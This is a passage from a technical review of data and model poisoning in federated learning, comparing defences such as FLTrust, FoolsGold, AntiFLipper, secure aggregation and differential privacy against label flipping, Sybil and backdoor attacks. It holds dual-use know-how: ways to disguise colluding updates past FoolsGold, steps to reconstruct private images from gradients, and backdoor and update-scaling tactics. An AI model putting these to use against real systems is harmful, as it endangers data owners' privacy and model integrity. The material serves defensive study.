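They divided 100 clients into ten groups of ten by the class that made up half of each client's data. Twenty clients were malicious. Two of the attacks, Krum and Trim, are model poisoning attacks designed to defeat the Krum and trimmed-mean rules. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the main server uses SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for differences between groups.

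| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain averaging | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |

FoggyTrust gained 16 to 20 points against model poisoning but lost 1 to 3 points against label flipping. It was also slightly worse than FLTrust against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, where plain federated averaging did best. On MNIST, one version of FoggyTrust was ahead by 0.3 points.

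Rassou and Gonzalez explain that training on wrong labels still produces plausible updates that are consistent with one another. If these updates get higher scores than the honest ones, the model gets worse. Each fog node scores ten clients instead of 100, so it can tolerate fewer scoring errors.

Simple arithmetic supports the second part of this explanation. If 20 malicious clients were spread at random over ten groups, each group would have about a 2.5% chance of being at least half malicious, and the chance of at least one such group would be roughly one in four. Across all 100 clients, the malicious share is always 20%. Larger groups should therefore help, but Rassou and Gonzalez leave that test to future work. Another, simpler reason for the lack of gains is that label flipping hurt FLTrust by only half a point, so there was little to improve.

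The CIFAR-10 results need some caution because Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the 82% accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust without an attack. They got 53%, and suspect that the earlier work used an undisclosed starting point or extra preparation of the data. FoggyTrust also needs ten times as many clean examples as FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten nodes instead, its accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%.

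They also tried wildlife photographs from three African regions, which differ naturally from region to region. Plain federated averaging did best without an attack, under label flipping and even under the Trim attack. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so the other methods might have caught up with more training. But the result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that the plain mean can work best when clients' data differ greatly.

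### One party posing as many clients

One person can register many clients under different names, which is known as a Sybil attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that one or two fake clients can be enough. Each of their ten honest clients held images of a different MNIST digit. One fake client that labelled 1s as 7s made the model mistake 35.9% of 1s for 7s, and two made it mistake 96.2%. This fits the one-half threshold, because only one honest client had any 1s, so one fake client could match its influence and two had twice as much.

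Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that fake clients with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do:

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, since a common goal shows more clearly over many rounds than in one.
2. It computes the cosine between the totals of every pair of clients.
3. If one client of a pair has a less suspicious record than the other, the server reduces the similarity it counts against that client.
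4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

Two fake clients with a similarity of 0.95 would each start with a weight of 0.05, which the last step reduces to zero. A client whose highest similarity is 0.2 would keep its full weight.

FoolsGold needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers, and it stopped an attack by 990 fake clients in a system with only 10 honest ones. It does worst against a single attacker, because no accomplice sends similar updates. In one such test, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum, which can remove a single outlier.

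An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can disguise his clients. If he wants to send the update a twice, he can send a + z from one client and a − z from another, where z is random noise. The two updates look different but still add up to 2a. This worked when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or so. He can also have his clients send poisoned updates only while their records look sufficiently different. If he sets a very cautious threshold for this, he would need at least ten fake clients for every honest one that opposes him, but Fung and colleagues concede that the attack can succeed.

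FLTrust gives a client a higher score when its update resembles the server's, while FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates resemble each other. Two honest hospitals with similar patients could therefore score well under FLTrust and badly under FoolsGold.

Later tests partly support FoolsGold. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found it much more resistant to fake clients than federated averaging on CIFAR-10, and adapted FoolsGold to networks without a server. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), one backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST succeeded about 3% of the time against FoolsGold, compared with 92% to 98% against federated averaging.

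### Letting clients test the model

Clients have labelled data that the server lacks, so they can help check the global model. In *BaFFLe* (2020), clients test each new global model on their own data and vote to accept or reject it. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation. But if only one hospital has patients with a certain disease, the others may not notice that the model has stopped recognising it.

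Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use clients' tests to judge the clients themselves. A client with flipped labels should find that the global model does badly on its data, as long as honest clients have mostly shaped the model. The method works as follows:

1. A protected program on each client measures the global model's accuracy on the client's own labels and sends it to the server with the update.
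2. The server compares each accuracy with the average. It multiplies the squared difference by 0.1, then subtracts the result from the client's trust score if the accuracy was below average, or adds it if it was above.
3. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These are the clients' weights.
4. From the third round, it counts how often a client's score is below 0.0005. After six times, it excludes the client permanently.

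With 100 clients, each client starts with a score of 0.01. If the average accuracy is 60% and one client reports 10%, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, which is more than its entire score. A client that reports 50% loses only 0.001, but if it stays ten points below average, it will drop below the threshold in the tenth round and be excluded after the fifteenth (ignoring the rescaling). An honest hospital with difficult cases could easily be excluded this way. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a client with very unusual data or honest labelling errors may look exactly like an attacker.

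The method requires a lot of trust in the client's device. The attacker may change labels, but he must not be able to alter the training program, the update, the accuracy test or its result. If he can replace the result with an average accuracy, he will escape detection. To prevent such tampering, Rahman and colleagues suggest using a trusted execution environment or an app whose integrity the server can verify. The program must also test the model on the same labels it uses for training, or an attacker could keep a correctly labelled set for the test. Even with these safeguards, the method cannot verify whether a label is true.

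In their experiments, 40% of the clients swapped all their labels in pairs, for example changing 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s. There were 100 clients for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over all rounds. "Clustering" is Tolpegin and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and clients' data | Federated averaging | FoolsGold | Median | Clustering | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
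| MNIST, similar | 51.9 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| MNIST, different | 54.0 | 3.6 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 47.2 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, different | 51.0 | 56.0 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 68.2 |

AntiFLipper found every malicious client within 18 rounds and excluded no honest ones. It clearly outperformed the other methods in the table only on CIFAR-10 with different data. On MNIST, the server needed about 3 milliseconds per round to combine the updates, compared with about 120 for LFighter, but testing the model added an estimated 11% to the clients' computation. The comparison did not include FLTrust.

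With FoolsGold, the model's accuracy on MNIST was 0.4%. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the model must have learned the attackers' labels. Rahman and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between honest clients, but FoolsGold did even worse when those clients' data were similar. Perhaps it penalised them for resembling each other. In Fung and colleagues' tests, by contrast, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time however similar the clients' data were, though there were only five fake clients.

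Swapping every label also makes attackers unusually easy to find. If they flipped only one of ten equally common classes, the gap in accuracy between them and the honest clients would be about a tenth as large. Because AntiFLipper squares the difference, the penalty would be about a hundredth as large. Rahman and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Reputations and blockchains

A reputation carries over from round to round, so one odd update need not ruin an honest client's standing. The CONTRA defence combines reputations with similarity checks. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a scheme of this type, in which the server adjusts each client's reputation by comparing the clients' updates. The server then removes clients that seem malicious or contribute nothing, and it needs no clean dataset.

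Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, give a formula for a system without a permanent server, in which the participants elect a leader each round:

new trust = (1 − α) · old trust + α · (1 − d / d_max) − penalty

Here d is the distance of a participant's parameters from the centre of the main cluster, and d_max is the largest such distance in the round. A larger α makes the influence of past rounds fade faster. The penalty applies only if someone has tampered with the data in transit or the record doesn't match.

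Suppose α is 0.1 and a participant that has built up a trust of 1 sends the most distant update of the round. Its trust falls only to 0.9, and it would take seven such rounds to fall below 0.5. With an α of 0.5, a single round would halve its trust, but an honest participant would lose just as much after one unusual batch of patients.

A client with a good record can still send a bad update. An attacker can behave well at first and start poisoning near the end of training, when Tolpegin and colleagues found attacks most harmful. An honest hospital can also start using faulty coding software after years of careful work.

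Dividing by d_max also means that the most distant participant always gets zero for the round, even if everyone is honest. A hospital with unusual patients could be the most distant every round, and its trust would shrink steadily towards zero.

The evidence for SwarmShield is weak. Justine and colleagues tested it with three participants, one of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 under label flipping, accuracy was 71.5% with SwarmShield and 59.3% without it. With no attack, accuracy was 58.0% with SwarmShield and 58.6% without it. The attack therefore did not reduce accuracy in the undefended model, and accuracy with SwarmShield was 13.5 points higher under attack than without one. An attack should not cause such a gain, so something else probably differed between the runs.

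SwarmShield stores its trust scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Participants also publish a hash of their parameters on the ledger. A hash is a short code that changes if the parameters change, so the leader recomputes it to check that the parameters it received match the published hash. The ledger makes it hard for a leader to secretly change a participant's trust score, or for a participant to deny what it sent.

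A matching hash and a blockchain record do not show that a label is true. If a hospital labels tumours as healthy tissue and trains on those labels, the hash of its parameters will still match, and the blockchain will accurately record a bad update. The record could help investigators trace the damage later, but only if someone also kept the updates, because an update cannot be reconstructed from the hash used to confirm what a participant sent.

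## When privacy protection hides false data

Clustering, trust scores and most robust aggregation rules require access to individual updates. But clients have a good reason to hide their updates, because an update can reveal the data it came from.

### What an update reveals

The label is the easiest part to recover. For a single example, the only negative entry in the class-score gradient p − y belongs to the labelled class, so anyone who sees this gradient can read off the label. Wei and colleagues describe how an attacker can then reconstruct an image:

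1. The attacker obtains a client's gradient and a copy of the model. The server normally has both.
2. He starts with a random image or a simple pattern and computes the gradient that the model would produce for it.
3. He measures how far this gradient is from the client's.
4. He changes the image slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this until the two gradients nearly match. By then, his image may look almost identical to the private one.

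An early version of the attack worked on batches of up to eight images, and a later one on a batch of 100. Updates reveal less in later rounds, when gradients are small, and after several local training steps. Text can leak without any reconstruction because some language models store a separate list of numbers for each word. Training changes only the lists for words in the batch, so the update shows which words a person typed.

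If a server could reconstruct a scan and its label, a radiologist could check whether the label was right. Protection against reconstruction also prevents this check.

### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts.

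Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 10 for one parameter, and C has trained on false data. All calculations wrap around at 100, so −10 becomes 90.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 40 + 15 | 57 |
| B | 3 | − 40 + 27 | 90 |
| C | 10 | − 15 − 27 | 68 |

The messages add up to 215, which wraps around to 15. This is the true sum, since each mask is added once and subtracted once. On its own, each message looks like a random number between 0 and 99.

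If C goes offline before sending its message, two masks remain, and the server gets 47 instead of 5. To prevent this, clients give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

The masks also hide the false data. C's update is far above the other two, but its message lies between theirs, and three honest updates of 5 would have produced the same sum. The server therefore cannot compute a median, look for clusters, compare C's update with a clean reference or leave C out. It can still test the new global model, but only as a whole. Cryptographic methods can in principle apply a robust rule to hidden updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the general-purpose ones too resource-intensive.

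### Smaller groups or more servers

One compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply the median or another robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing.

Larger groups protect privacy better but are more likely to contain an attacker. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms groups at random. With groups of five, about 58% are free of attackers. With groups of ten, only 33% are, so most of the averages are contaminated and the median's guarantee no longer holds. A large group also dilutes a poisoned update, making it harder to notice. Rejecting a group of ten because of one attacker also discards nine honest updates.

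With pairs, about 81% of the groups would be clean. But if one member of a pair shares its update with the server, the server can subtract it from the sum and learn the other member's update.

Another option is to split each update between servers run by different organisations. A client with an update of 10 could send 68 to one server and 42 to another, which add up to 110 and wrap around at 100 to give 10. Neither server can learn anything about the update from its own number, but the servers can exchange messages to compute much more than a sum.

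In *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack*, Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi (2023) propose a system of shared computation that runs each hospital's model in encrypted form to look for signs of label flipping, and removes suspicious models. Several blockchain nodes then combine the rest. Judging a model by its predictions still requires correctly labelled examples.

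Splitting updates between servers protects privacy only if the servers don't pool what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues learned from companies in the field that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues add in *Armadillo* (2025) that a single company can rarely keep its own servers properly isolated from each other, and that outside servers bring extra engineering work and operational risks.

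### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

With a single server, each client can prove that its hidden update satisfies a rule. The client first sends a commitment, a code that fixes the update without revealing it, and then a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update satisfies the rule but reveals nothing else about it.

The usual rule is a limit on the update's length. Ma and colleagues use the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, while no negative number is. To prove that an update x is no longer than B, the client finds four whole numbers such that:

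B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

The update (6, −3, 2) has a length of 7. If the limit is 10, the four squares must add up to 100 − 49 = 51, and 7² + 1² + 1² + 0² does. An update of length 11 would leave 100 − 121 = −21, which can't be a sum of squares because it is negative. The client proves that it knows four numbers that work without disclosing them. It must also prove that the numbers are too small to wrap around, because otherwise a huge update could pass as a short one.

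Lycklama and colleagues built such proofs into a working system, RoFL. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a client took about 155 seconds to produce the proof on a powerful machine and about 500 on a weaker one. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Each client uploaded 51 to 75 megabytes, 48 to 72 times as much as without protection.

A version of the check that needs less computation limits the size of each parameter instead of the total length of the update, and tests only a random sample of parameters. The server chooses the sample after the client has committed to its update, so the client cannot prepare for it. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss the violation about once in 100 million times. But an attacker who fits the whole attack into 0.05% of the parameters will escape the same check about 16% of the time.

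The table shows the seconds per round with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures marked with an asterisk.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | All parameters checked | Random sample checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 19,000 | 2 | 122 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 251 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,216* | 131 |
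| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,386* | 1,114 |

The proofs add relatively little time to the Shakespeare task because the training itself is slow. A malicious client could also block training in RoFL by tampering with its masks so that they no longer cancel. The server must then abandon the round and start again with other clients.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to remove bad updates and continue. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces for the other clients, who check them together under the server's supervision. This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

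EIFFeL can enforce any rule that can be computed from a single update and public settings. For example, it could in principle require a client to prove that its update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. Krum and clustering don't meet this condition because they compare different clients' updates.

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a training round on MNIST took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. But each client's computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, so with 1,000 clients, each would need about a hundred times as long.

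ACORN, a 2023 system by Bell and colleagues, combines masks that hide each client's update with proofs that the update's length is within a limit. One version can also remove cheating clients. There is little evidence about ACORN's overhead. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating secure aggregation, includes ACORN's masking but not its proofs. Ma and colleagues had to estimate the overhead for clients of the version that removes cheaters, because its developers had not implemented it.

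Armadillo requires an estimated 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN, but it needs only 3 rounds of messages to compute a sum, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN. Having fewer rounds matters when the clients are phones, because some drop out in every round. If 1% drop out each time, a protocol with 20 rounds loses about a fifth of its clients.

Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo only for small models. For an update with about 16,000 parameters, a client needed about 15 seconds on a recent Apple chip to produce its proofs, and uploaded 660 kilobytes. Each additional client added about 15 milliseconds to the server's computing time. McMahan and colleagues' larger digit-recognition network has roughly a hundred times as many parameters, so if proof time grew in proportion, each client would spend about 25 minutes on its proofs in every round.

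### A valid proof with false labels

These proofs show that an update obeys a rule, but not that the labels used to produce it are correct. A client that labels every dog as a cat and then trains normally may well produce an update of ordinary length with a valid proof. Ma and colleagues state in their abstract that malicious clients can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range. EIFFeL also keeps a malicious client's update in the sum if the update passes the check. Even a proof that a client had trained correctly on a particular dataset would not show that the dataset was accurate.

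Lycklama and colleagues measured how much harm an attacker can do within a length limit, which they set at 1.5 times the median length that clients reported. In each round, one client was malicious, out of 30 for handwritten digits and 40 for CIFAR-10.

The limit worked well against attacks on common images. The attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time when trying to make the model read 7s as 1s or green cars as birds. A limit also stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round, which it could otherwise do by multiplying its update by 30 or 100.

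Attacks on rare images were much more successful. The model classified half of the European-style 7s as 1s after 75 rounds, and half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500 rounds. In these tests, the attacker altered the updates directly. Changing only the training data also worked, though sometimes less well.

Rare images are vulnerable because honest clients seldom have examples that would correct the false labels. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a limit cannot stop these attacks without also preventing the model from learning honest rare cases. A tight limit could therefore hinder a hospital with correct labels for a rare disease as much as it hinders an attacker.

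EIFFeL's definition of security assumes that every honest client passes the check, so it doesn't cover a hospital whose honest update fails. That hospital can only alter its update or stay out of the round.

### Noise as a partial defence

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but not the finished model, which may still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this leakage. In a common version, each client caps the length of its update at C, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter.

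In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one client changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. (Many systems give this guarantee for single examples instead of whole clients.)

The guarantee also limits poisoning, because it bounds the influence of every client, including a malicious one. But it weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows, since k clients together can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). If ε is 1, one malicious client can make a bad model at most about 2.7 times as likely, while ten could make it up to about 22,000 times as likely.

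Wei and colleagues tested noise against label flipping on CIFAR-10. Without noise, the honest and poisoned updates formed separate clusters. When 10% of the clients were malicious, noise with C = 0.1 and σ = 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.01) hardly changed this separation. They conclude that noise with C = 0.5 and σ = 2 (a standard deviation of 1) can cancel the effect of the poisoning if few clients are malicious, but they don't expect it to work when attackers are in the majority.

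This explanation seems incomplete. Noise is as likely to push a parameter up as down, so much of it averages out over many clients and rounds, while the attackers keep pushing the same way. Shortening the updates to length C may explain part of the result, and C differed between the two tests. Noise that blurs the clusters would also make it harder for a server to find the attackers.

In further tests, Wei and colleagues found that noise removed only part of the poisoning effect and also lowered accuracy on classes that nobody had attacked. Kalapaaking and colleagues consider differential privacy ineffective against poisoning if the model is to stay accurate.

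### Noise that shrinks during training

Constant noise becomes more harmful as training goes on because honest gradients shrink. Wei and colleagues therefore propose shrinking the noise too, by basing its size on the largest gradient in each batch, up to the limit C, and by reducing σ from round to round. The table shows percentage accuracy without a poisoning attack. LFW is a collection of face photographs.

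| Dataset | No noise | Constant noise | Shrinking noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 95.6 | 97.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| LFW | 69.5 | 64.9 | 68.3 |

Shrinking noise lowered accuracy less than fixed noise did on all four datasets, and it prevented image reconstruction about as well or better. Wei and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if its error is below 0.4. The error was at most 0.17 without noise and at least 2.77 with either kind of noise.

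Shrinking the noise during training suits privacy, because updates reveal most in the early rounds, but poisoning does the most lasting damage late in training, when the noise is weakest. Wei and colleagues found that shrinking noise offered good protection when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious, but they acknowledge that the noise may become too weak late in training. Removing outliers with principal component analysis improved the results by a further 5% to 10%. However, the server needs to see individual updates to do this, and secure aggregation hides them.

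Wei and colleagues point out that noise can also widen the gap in accuracy between common and rare classes. A likely reason is that a rare class has few examples to outweigh the noise. Suppose 1,000 patients have a common disease and 10 have a rare one, and each patient's data would move a parameter for that disease by 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 would then be 2% of the total for the common disease but twice the total for the rare one. Shortening long gradients may make this worse, because the largest gradients tend to come from examples the model has not yet learned to recognise.

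## How much damage to expect in real systems

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations with at most 100 clients, often with a tenth or more of them malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2021 paper by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that such shares are unrealistic for systems that run on phones. Published defences had assumed that the attacker controls up to 50% of the clients, and published attacks had assumed up to 25%, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations.

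### What it costs to control phones

To alter updates, an attacker has to break into the software on each phone. Buying 250 million suitable devices, at an estimated price of about $25 each, would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app, but would then have to evade Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Someone with that much access could make money more directly from stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach more phones, but would probably also control the server and not need to poison anything.

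The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access. In a system with a billion phones, that is a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford, so the 0.01% limit is not firm.

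These costs restrain only attackers. A faulty app release could mislabel examples on every phone that installs it, at no expense to anyone.

### Small shares of attackers and a plain average

The researchers tested these shares on CIFAR-10, on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST (62 classes) and on Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round and took a plain average of their updates. In the data-poisoning attack, malicious clients flipped the labels of all their examples to lower overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

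| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because they come from the paper's introduction, but its evaluation section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. It is also unclear what 0.01% of clients means for the smaller datasets, since it works out to a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10 and half a client for Purchase.

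The table understates the damage from model poisoning. If nothing limits the length of an update, an attacker can multiply his by an enormous number, and the researchers state that selecting a single such client then prevents any further learning. The table shows losses of only 4 to 10 points because the researchers scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 73% in round 150 and collapsed in round 151 would still score 73%.

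This measure suits an operator who tests every version of the model and can return to the best one, but it is of little use for an operator who releases the last version. In the FEMNIST test, 0.01% of clients is three or four clients, and the server has a roughly 90% chance of drawing at least one of them within 500 rounds.

Larger rounds make this attack more dangerous. Gboard's Japanese model used 6,500 phones per round. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, about 48% of rounds would include at least one (1 − 0.9999⁶⁵⁰⁰). With a plain average and no limit on update length, the attack would probably strike within the first few rounds, before there was a good version of the model to restore. The claim that plain averaging is robust in practice therefore holds much better for false data than for altered updates.

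All these figures are for overall accuracy, which could easily hide a complete failure on one of the 100 classes in Purchase. The researchers chose to study untargeted attacks because such attacks affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time, but they concede that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with advanced defences.

### Two cheap defences

For model poisoning, the researchers recommend norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. At the shares of malicious clients they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings.

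Norm bounding takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons per round, while norm bounding calculates only 5,000 lengths. But norm bounding seems to protect less well over long training. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending altered updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while norm bounding lost up to 5 points.

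A badly chosen defence can do more harm than the attack. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients and no attack, norm bounding and the trimmed mean both matched the plain average's accuracy of 86.6%. The median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum lowered accuracy by about 40 points, compared with 1.5 points for data poisoning by 0.1% of clients.

The other easy defence is to cap how much data each client may use, since more mislabelled examples produce larger and more harmful updates. In the CIFAR-10 test, an honest client had about 50 images, but a malicious client could have 50,000 mislabelled ones. With 0.1% of the 1,000 clients malicious, the single attacker could hold about as many examples as the other 999 clients combined.

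The researchers call a cap on each client's data highly effective and suggest 100 times the average as a realistic maximum. But they also describe the losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 as negligible when up to 1% of clients are malicious, even if each malicious client holds 1,000 times the average. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 images, the same amount that had led to a 1.5-point loss. They apparently count such a loss as negligible, so it isn't clear how much the cap adds.

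Capping the number of examples per client has a separate benefit if the server weights clients by how many examples they have. Suppose one attacker with 50,000 examples joins 24 honest clients with 50 each. Without a cap, the attacker gets 98% of the weight in that round. A cap of 5,000 examples, 100 times the size of an honest client's dataset, still leaves the attacker with 81%, while a cap of 50 leaves 4%. A useful cap would therefore have to be close to the size of an ordinary client's dataset, which would also reduce the influence of honest clients with a lot of data.

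The server can't see how many examples a client has, so the training program on the client must apply the cap. This works against data poisoning, where the attacker doesn't change the program, but an attacker who controls the program can ignore the cap. Similarly, a server that uses secure aggregation can't measure the length of each update, so clients must prove that they obey the length limit.

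### Data poisoning between institutions

*Back to the Drawing Board* concludes that data poisoning has no effect on cross-silo federations, even those that use plain averaging. In its test, 50 institutions trained on data from their users, a small percentage of whom supplied poisoned data. Accuracy did not noticeably fall when the malicious users were spread evenly over the institutions, because honest users outnumbered them in each one, or when they were concentrated in a few institutions, because honest institutions outnumbered the affected ones.

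This is a fair model of a bank with some dishonest customers, but a poor model of a hospital whose faulty coding table can mislabel every patient with a certain disease. The number of members also matters, since one hospital out of 50 equal ones has 2% of the weight, while one out of four has 25%. Many medical federations are closer to four members than to 50, and their members care about accuracy on individual diseases as well as overall. The test therefore gives little reassurance to a small consortium worried about honest mistakes.

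### Newer tests with more realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also argues that research exaggerates the danger. Many attacks assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round, but a real server draws clients at random for each round. Suppose it draws 10 out of 100, and an attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round. By the paper's calculation, the attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of this. (The number falls to 69 if clients are drawn without replacement, as they would be in practice.) With 10 malicious clients, only about 0.8% of rounds would include four or more.

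Random selection makes a steady attack much harder for a lone client than for a group. Chen and colleagues correctly calculate that a single client has only a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵) of being drawn in five particular rounds in a row. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be drawn each time. This happens in about 67% of rounds, so the attacker has about a 13% chance of being present in all five.

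Researchers tested backdoors and untargeted attacks on image, text and tabular data, with 1% to 10% of the clients malicious. The server took a plain average of the clients' updates and used no defence. Clients differed in their data, computing power and connections, so slow ones could miss a round. Under these conditions, attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset than in idealised tests. Several attacks that had seemed consistently strong either lost their effect or clearly damaged the model's normal performance, which makes an attack easier to notice.

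Their shares of malicious clients are still 10 to 100 times the limit that *Back to the Drawing Board* proposes for data poisoning. Such shares are more plausible in a federation of 100 organisations or factory sensors, where a single malicious client is already 1%, than in one of a billion phones.

Chen and colleagues also suggest judging an attack by the average and variation of its effect over the last 10% of rounds, because a result from the final round alone may be a fluke. This is a better way to compare attacks, but an operator usually releases one version of the model, and Tolpegin and colleagues found that its quality can depend on who took part in the final round. The damage to the released version may therefore be worse than the average.

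The plain average is still the relevant case for many users. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, including Google's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's, and only three offer a defence against poisoning, either Krum or its relative Bulyan. This suggests that someone who installs such software and keeps the default settings will often get no defence. The list doesn't show that working systems are unprotected, because some of the platforms are only simulators and companies can add their own checks.

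*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of attacks and defences, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with two training methods and two levels of heterogeneity, for 2,040 settings in total. Its purpose was to give all the defences a common test, replacing separate tests in which developers chose the few attacks their own defence faced.

The attacks that altered updates ranked differently on the two datasets. On MNIST, the three most damaging attacks disguise harmful updates as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attacks included two crude ones, which send random noise or reverse the direction of the update. Chen and colleagues also found that an attack's strength depends on the dataset. Testing a defence only on MNIST may therefore miss the attacks that do the most damage on other datasets.

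The benchmark is less useful for estimating risk. Every client, including the malicious ones, takes part in every round, as in a small group of institutions. The three attacks that did best on MNIST also use information about other clients' updates, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic for an attacker who controls only a few clients. Ten of the 17 defences were designed on the assumption that all clients' data have the same distribution, which is rarely true of hospitals or phones.

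### Fine-tuning a model that already works

Many organisations now start with a model that has already learned the task and use federated learning only to adapt it. Perifanis and Pavlidis did this in their experiment with sketches, where label flipping failed unless the attackers held most of the circles. Clients trained only the last layer, 1.3% of the network's parameters, for 50 rounds. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so attackers could use only the features it already recognised.

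Backdoors needed a much smaller share of the data. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled them as donuts. The table shows how often the final model misclassified other sketches with this pattern as donuts. The FLTrust server's root dataset was 1,000 clean sketches left over from the original training.

| Malicious clients | Share of all training examples with the pattern | Plain average | FLTrust |
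|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 20.0% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

With plain averaging, the attack lowered the final model's accuracy on normal sketches by at most 0.8 points, so measuring that accuracy would hardly have revealed the backdoor. The attack was still getting stronger when training stopped.

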